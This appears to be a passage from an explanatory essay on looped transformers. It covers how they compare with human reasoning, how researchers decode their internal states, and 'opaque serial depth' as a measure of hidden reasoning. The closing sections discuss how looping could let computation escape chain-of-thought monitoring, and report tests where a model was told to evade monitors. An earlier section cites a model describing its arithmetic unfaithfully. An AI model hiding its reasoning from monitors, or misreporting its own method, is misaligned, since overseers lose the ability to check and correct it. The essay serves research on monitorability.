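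The network also made human-like mistakes, such as treating each word as a separate symbol when one should have modified another. This similarity is less impressive than its accuracy, because some of the training answers included typical human errors by design. Still, the similarity shows how strongly training can determine whether a network behaves like a person. On standard tests of systematic generalisation, the same kind of transformer made far more errors after conventional training.

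This is a serious alternative to the idea that recurrence makes networks generalise as people do, since the transformer has no loops over depth. It does reuse its layers in one sense, because it runs them again for each symbol of its answer. The experiment also didn't include a looped network, so we don't know whether loops would have helped. Human-like generalisation to new combinations evidently doesn't guarantee generalisation to greater lengths, since the transformer failed when the correct answers were longer than any in training. The looped networks of Fan and colleagues did well at length generalisation, though on other tasks.

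### Looped language models and human thought

There may be no published test that compares a looped language model with human response times or errors. The main papers on Huginn, Ouro and Loopie compare them with other models. The closest comparison with the brain is in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which concerns global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain uses recurrent signals to keep selected information active and makes it available to many processes at once. The paper reports that Ouro and Huginn have something like this workspace. But a model could fit this theory of the brain without matching human response times or errors.

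In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue that looping over depth is the wrong kind of recurrence for much of human thought. They describe the mind as a state that changes with each new piece of information, as when someone follows the five cards. When people read that Fred took out his fishing pole and drove to the bank, they effortlessly take the bank to be a river bank, and they remember this as they read on.

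In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash advised Fred on footwear for a river bank, then said he would probably find a cash machine there. Newer models make this error much less often. In *Racing thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2025) found that deep layers of a smaller model computed the right meaning of "bank", but the early layers that processed later words couldn't use the result.

A loop over depth would run the early layers again after the deep layers have computed a meaning. However, if each change in the state depends on the one before, it still needs a later layer or loop, so a long enough series of changes will exceed any fixed number of loops. Mozer and colleagues conclude that a network can track an arbitrary state indefinitely only if it processes the text in order, even during training, instead of all in parallel. For example, deep layers could pass their results to earlier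 layers after each word or block of several words. They base their argument on architecture and examples of model errors, and report no human data. The argument still suggests that a looped transformer's repetition differs from the way a person updates a picture of events while reading.

Researchers could test deliberation directly by giving people and looped networks the same lists of card rearrangements. If people follow one instruction at a time, their response times should grow in proportion to the length of the list. The networks of Zhang and colleagues would probably match this pattern, because they extend their correct answers at a steady speed. A network that combined instructions in pairs would not match it, because doubling the list would add only one round.

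Similar timing in people and networks would not be enough to show that they reason in the same steps, because a network can advance steadily while updating every position at once. Researchers could also replace a correct arrangement with a wrong one halfway through. A person who didn't notice would carry the mistake to the end, whereas one of Zhang and colleagues' A5 networks almost always restored the right result. Asking for an explanation would be a poorer test, since a language model can describe the school method of addition after using a different one.

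## Whether looped reasoning can be read, compared with written reasoning

The most familiar kind of explicit reasoning is a series of steps in words. A chain of thought passes words from one step to the next, whereas a loop passes a vector of numbers for each position, and these numbers need not correspond to words. A vector with 4,096 16-bit entries takes up 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes up 17.

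Written reasoning can also be an inaccurate account of the computation behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 by one method but described another, in which it carried a 1. But text is the only way for an ordinary transformer to send a result from its later layers back to its earlier ones (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*), so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. In a looped model, some of those steps can happen between tokens, so it matters whether anyone can read the model's internal vectors.

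### Looking for steps in Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested whether Huginn's loops carry out arithmetic one step at a time. The researchers gave Huginn about 2,000 problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer immediately. With 16 loops, it got only 19% right.

In 2 × 3 + 1, a model working in steps should compute 6 before 7. The researchers selected 67 problems that Huginn had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. After each loop, they decoded the model's state and checked how highly each result ranked among all possible tokens. Both results rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. Their order reversed around the sixth loop in most examples. This might mean the model was revising its answer, but the researchers did not investigate it further.

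Different methods of reading Huginn's internal states gave very different results. Unlike the logit lens, the "coda lens" first passes a state through the two layers that normally follow Huginn's loops. After the last of the four layers in the looped block, the coda lens gave digits such as 6, 5 and 1, while the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse". After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Failing to find a number with one lens is therefore weak evidence that the state doesn't contain it.

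Extra loops also did little to replace written steps on the GSM8K maths problems. Without written steps, accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and using up to 256 loops did not raise it further.

### Watching an answer change

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about the same model. They gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, ran it for 30 loops, and used its final layers to decode its answer after every loop. When they asked what kind of animal a starfish is, the probability was first spread over all the options, then shifted towards "fish", and finally settled on "echinoderm".

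A change of answer counted as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, and the new answer was correct 52% of the time. Predictions also took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible.

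Cui and Ye call this a search, but they show only which option the model favoured after each loop, not why its choice changed. The model could be comparing options one by one or gradually combining evidence about all four. Such a change doesn't require a loop, since Hu and colleagues found that OLMo-2 13B, which has none, often favours a tempting wrong city in its middle layers before settling on the right one.

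The two studies of Huginn are compatible because Cui and Ye tracked candidate answers already in the question, whereas the arithmetic study looked for an intermediate result that the model had to compute. Decoding the current best answer after every loop is easier than decoding the steps that led to it.

### Intermediate ideas in Ouro

Ouro provides a better example of a readable intermediate step. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* decodes Ouro's internal states with a tool that estimates how a small change in one state affects a later one, averaged over many texts. One prompt was a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In the first loop, the middle layers yielded only words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second loop they yielded "Italy", which was not in the question, and they still did in the last two loops.

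Other examples show less of a sequence. When the researchers asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Paris was already the top answer after one loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared after the second loop, but the answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth. On ordinary text, the prediction after the third loop matched the final one for 92% of tokens. In an informal test described online, Ouro's prediction was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens. A log of its predictions would therefore show little change for most tokens, and where the prediction did change, a reader couldn't tell from the log why.

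The study also compared how often the logit lens, applied partway through each model, gave the token that the model actually produced:

| Model and place | Match with the token produced |
|---|---|
| Ouro, at the end of a loop | 64–71% |
| Ouro, within a loop | 1–7% |
| Huginn, throughout its loops | 15–25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an unlooped model, in its middle layers | 9% at most |

Huginn's state after all its layers scored only 63% on this measure, so the states at the ends of Ouro's loops are about as readable as a finished output.

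An idea can stay readable in every loop without being part of a sequence of steps. In a question about the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable in Huginn from the second or third loop onwards. But Huginn receives the input afresh at every loop, and when the researchers cut it off, the answers they were tracking disappeared within one loop. When they substituted the input from a different question, even as late as the twelfth loop, the final answer always changed to match the new question. Huginn seems to keep recomputing the answer from the question instead of storing it and moving on to another step.

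### Why training can keep states readable

Training explains much of this pattern. Ouro's training scores its prediction after every loop, which directly pushes the state after each loop towards something the output layer can read. Huginn's training scores only the final prediction but varies the number of loops. Loop 12 may be the last loop for one example and an intermediate one for the next, so the state after it has to support a good prediction in either case. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* suggests that this is why Huginn is weakly readable throughout.

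This would also explain why the coda lens shows digits after the last layer of the block but not after the first. During training, Huginn's final layers receive only the output of complete loops, so training does not push the states within a loop toward a form those layers can decode. If a network always ran the same number of loops and training scored only the last one, the states at the end of its earlier loops would not be pushed toward that form either.

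Decoding the state after any loop gives the output the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Cui and Ye argue that varying the loop count therefore makes every state exactly readable. However, the next loop receives the whole vector, which may contain information that doesn't affect the current prediction. Training for early stopping encourages the model to have an answer ready after each loop, but doesn't require it to show how it reached that answer.

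### Measuring how much can happen between words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *opaque serial depth* as a measure of how much hidden reasoning a model could do. It is the length of the longest series of dependent operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to it, as with the depth of a Boolean circuit.

The exact minimum depth is usually too hard to find, so researchers calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. In an ordinary transformer, the depth hardly depends on how much the model writes, because the count restarts at each new token, which people can read.

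The result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count text if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. They exclude invented tokens with no human meaning and vectors that a model feeds back to itself. An earlier version from Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for standard transformers:

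$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 D\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17)$$

Here L is the number of layer applications, D is the width of the hidden state and T is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer application adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations. Ignoring small extras such as input injection, this gives:

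| Design | Layer applications per token | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, run once | 32 | 2,624 |
| 32 layers, looped twice | 64 | 5,248 |
| 64 distinct layers | 64 | 5,248 |
| 32 layers, looped seven times | 224 | 18,368 |

A model that loops 32 layers twice can therefore do exactly as much unseen serial computation as one with 64 distinct layers. If either model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its depth would stay at 5,248, but if it fed back 1,000 vectors instead, its depth would be about 5.2 million. Redwood Research reports that no openly available model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. The 32-layer model would pass that depth on its seventh loop.

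The measure gives the longest possible path, whether or not a model uses it well. It also doesn't depend on how clear the text is. Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable even if later training garbles it, because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth before training starts. Decoding a loop doesn't lower the score either. Ouro's second loop may contain "Italy" in a form that researchers can read, but the third loop still receives a vector, not just that word.

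### How stored vectors can lengthen the path

The calculation for looped models assumes that unreadable information can't build up from one token to the next. Whether this is true depends on how the model stores its vectors for earlier tokens.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads vectors from the same level of earlier tokens. Information can therefore move to later tokens or higher layers but never to lower layers, so no path can include more layer applications than the model performs for one token. A looped model that stores a separate set of vectors for each loop has the same limit.

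To save memory, a developer might instead let the loops share storage. Suppose the 32-layer model runs twice and the second loop overwrites what the first one stored. The next token's first loop then reads vectors from the previous token's second loop, so results from late in one token's computation reach an early stage of the next without passing through words. Each new token can add about 32 layer applications to the path, so 1,000 tokens allow a path of roughly 32,000 layer applications instead of 64. Huginn's developers describe a scheme of this kind and acknowledge that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests.

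The direction of sharing determines whether it lengthens the path that information can take. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses vectors from the first pass for distant text. This doesn't lengthen the path, because information still moves only from an earlier stage to a later one. A longer path also doesn't guarantee that a model can reason along it. If a model processes all the positions of a text in parallel during training, it gets no practice using a path that requires one token to finish before the next begins.

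### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A public argument about these distinctions began in September 2026, after The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses loops. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*). Some looped models can still reason in writing. Huginn can write out its working, and its loops add computation before each written token. Kahn is therefore wrong to say, as a general description, that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer.

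Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as Sheffield and colleagues quote him. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This suggests that Astra contains loops, but OpenAI has not published its design, so it is unconfirmed which layers repeat, how many times, and whether training used more loops than the released model. It is also unclear whether Pachocki measured the path for one token or for a whole response, which would matter if Astra's loops share stored vectors.

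The argument for not worrying about the loops themselves is that models of equal depth are equally hard to read. Astral Codex Ten points out that developers had been adding layers for years without similar objections, and that a loop is another way to add depth. A looped model may even be somewhat easier to study than a model of equal depth whose layers don't share weights. In Huginn, decoding tools that researchers fitted separately to the eighth and twelfth loops were almost identical, so a tool made for one loop can be used on another.

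The opposing argument concerns future models. To make an untied model deeper, a developer has to add layers and train them, whereas a looped model can in principle run its existing layers more times. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Redwood Research adds that even doubling a model's depth through looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

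Raising the loop count may be less useful than this suggests. Huginn's maths scores without written steps stopped improving after 32 loops, and Loopie's gains shrank quickly after the second loop. Every loop also takes computing power that the model could use to write more. But these results come from much smaller models than Astra, and better training could change them. Equal depth is therefore a reasonable answer to concerns about a model with a known, fixed number of loops, but we can infer little from it about later models.

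Astra's written reasoning is less informative than that of earlier OpenAI models. The Stack reports that it is often shorter and leaves out relevant evidence, and that OpenAI is confident that architectural changes did not cause this. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) attributes the decline to models increasingly mixing reasoning with communication and tool use, becoming better at controlling their own reasoning, and being able to do more without writing anything.

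Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and says greater depth could be a significant factor. Pachocki's last explanation doesn't by itself rule out a contribution from the architecture, because more depth is one way for a model to do more without writing. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by comparing Astra with an otherwise similar model that runs each layer once, but has not published such a comparison.
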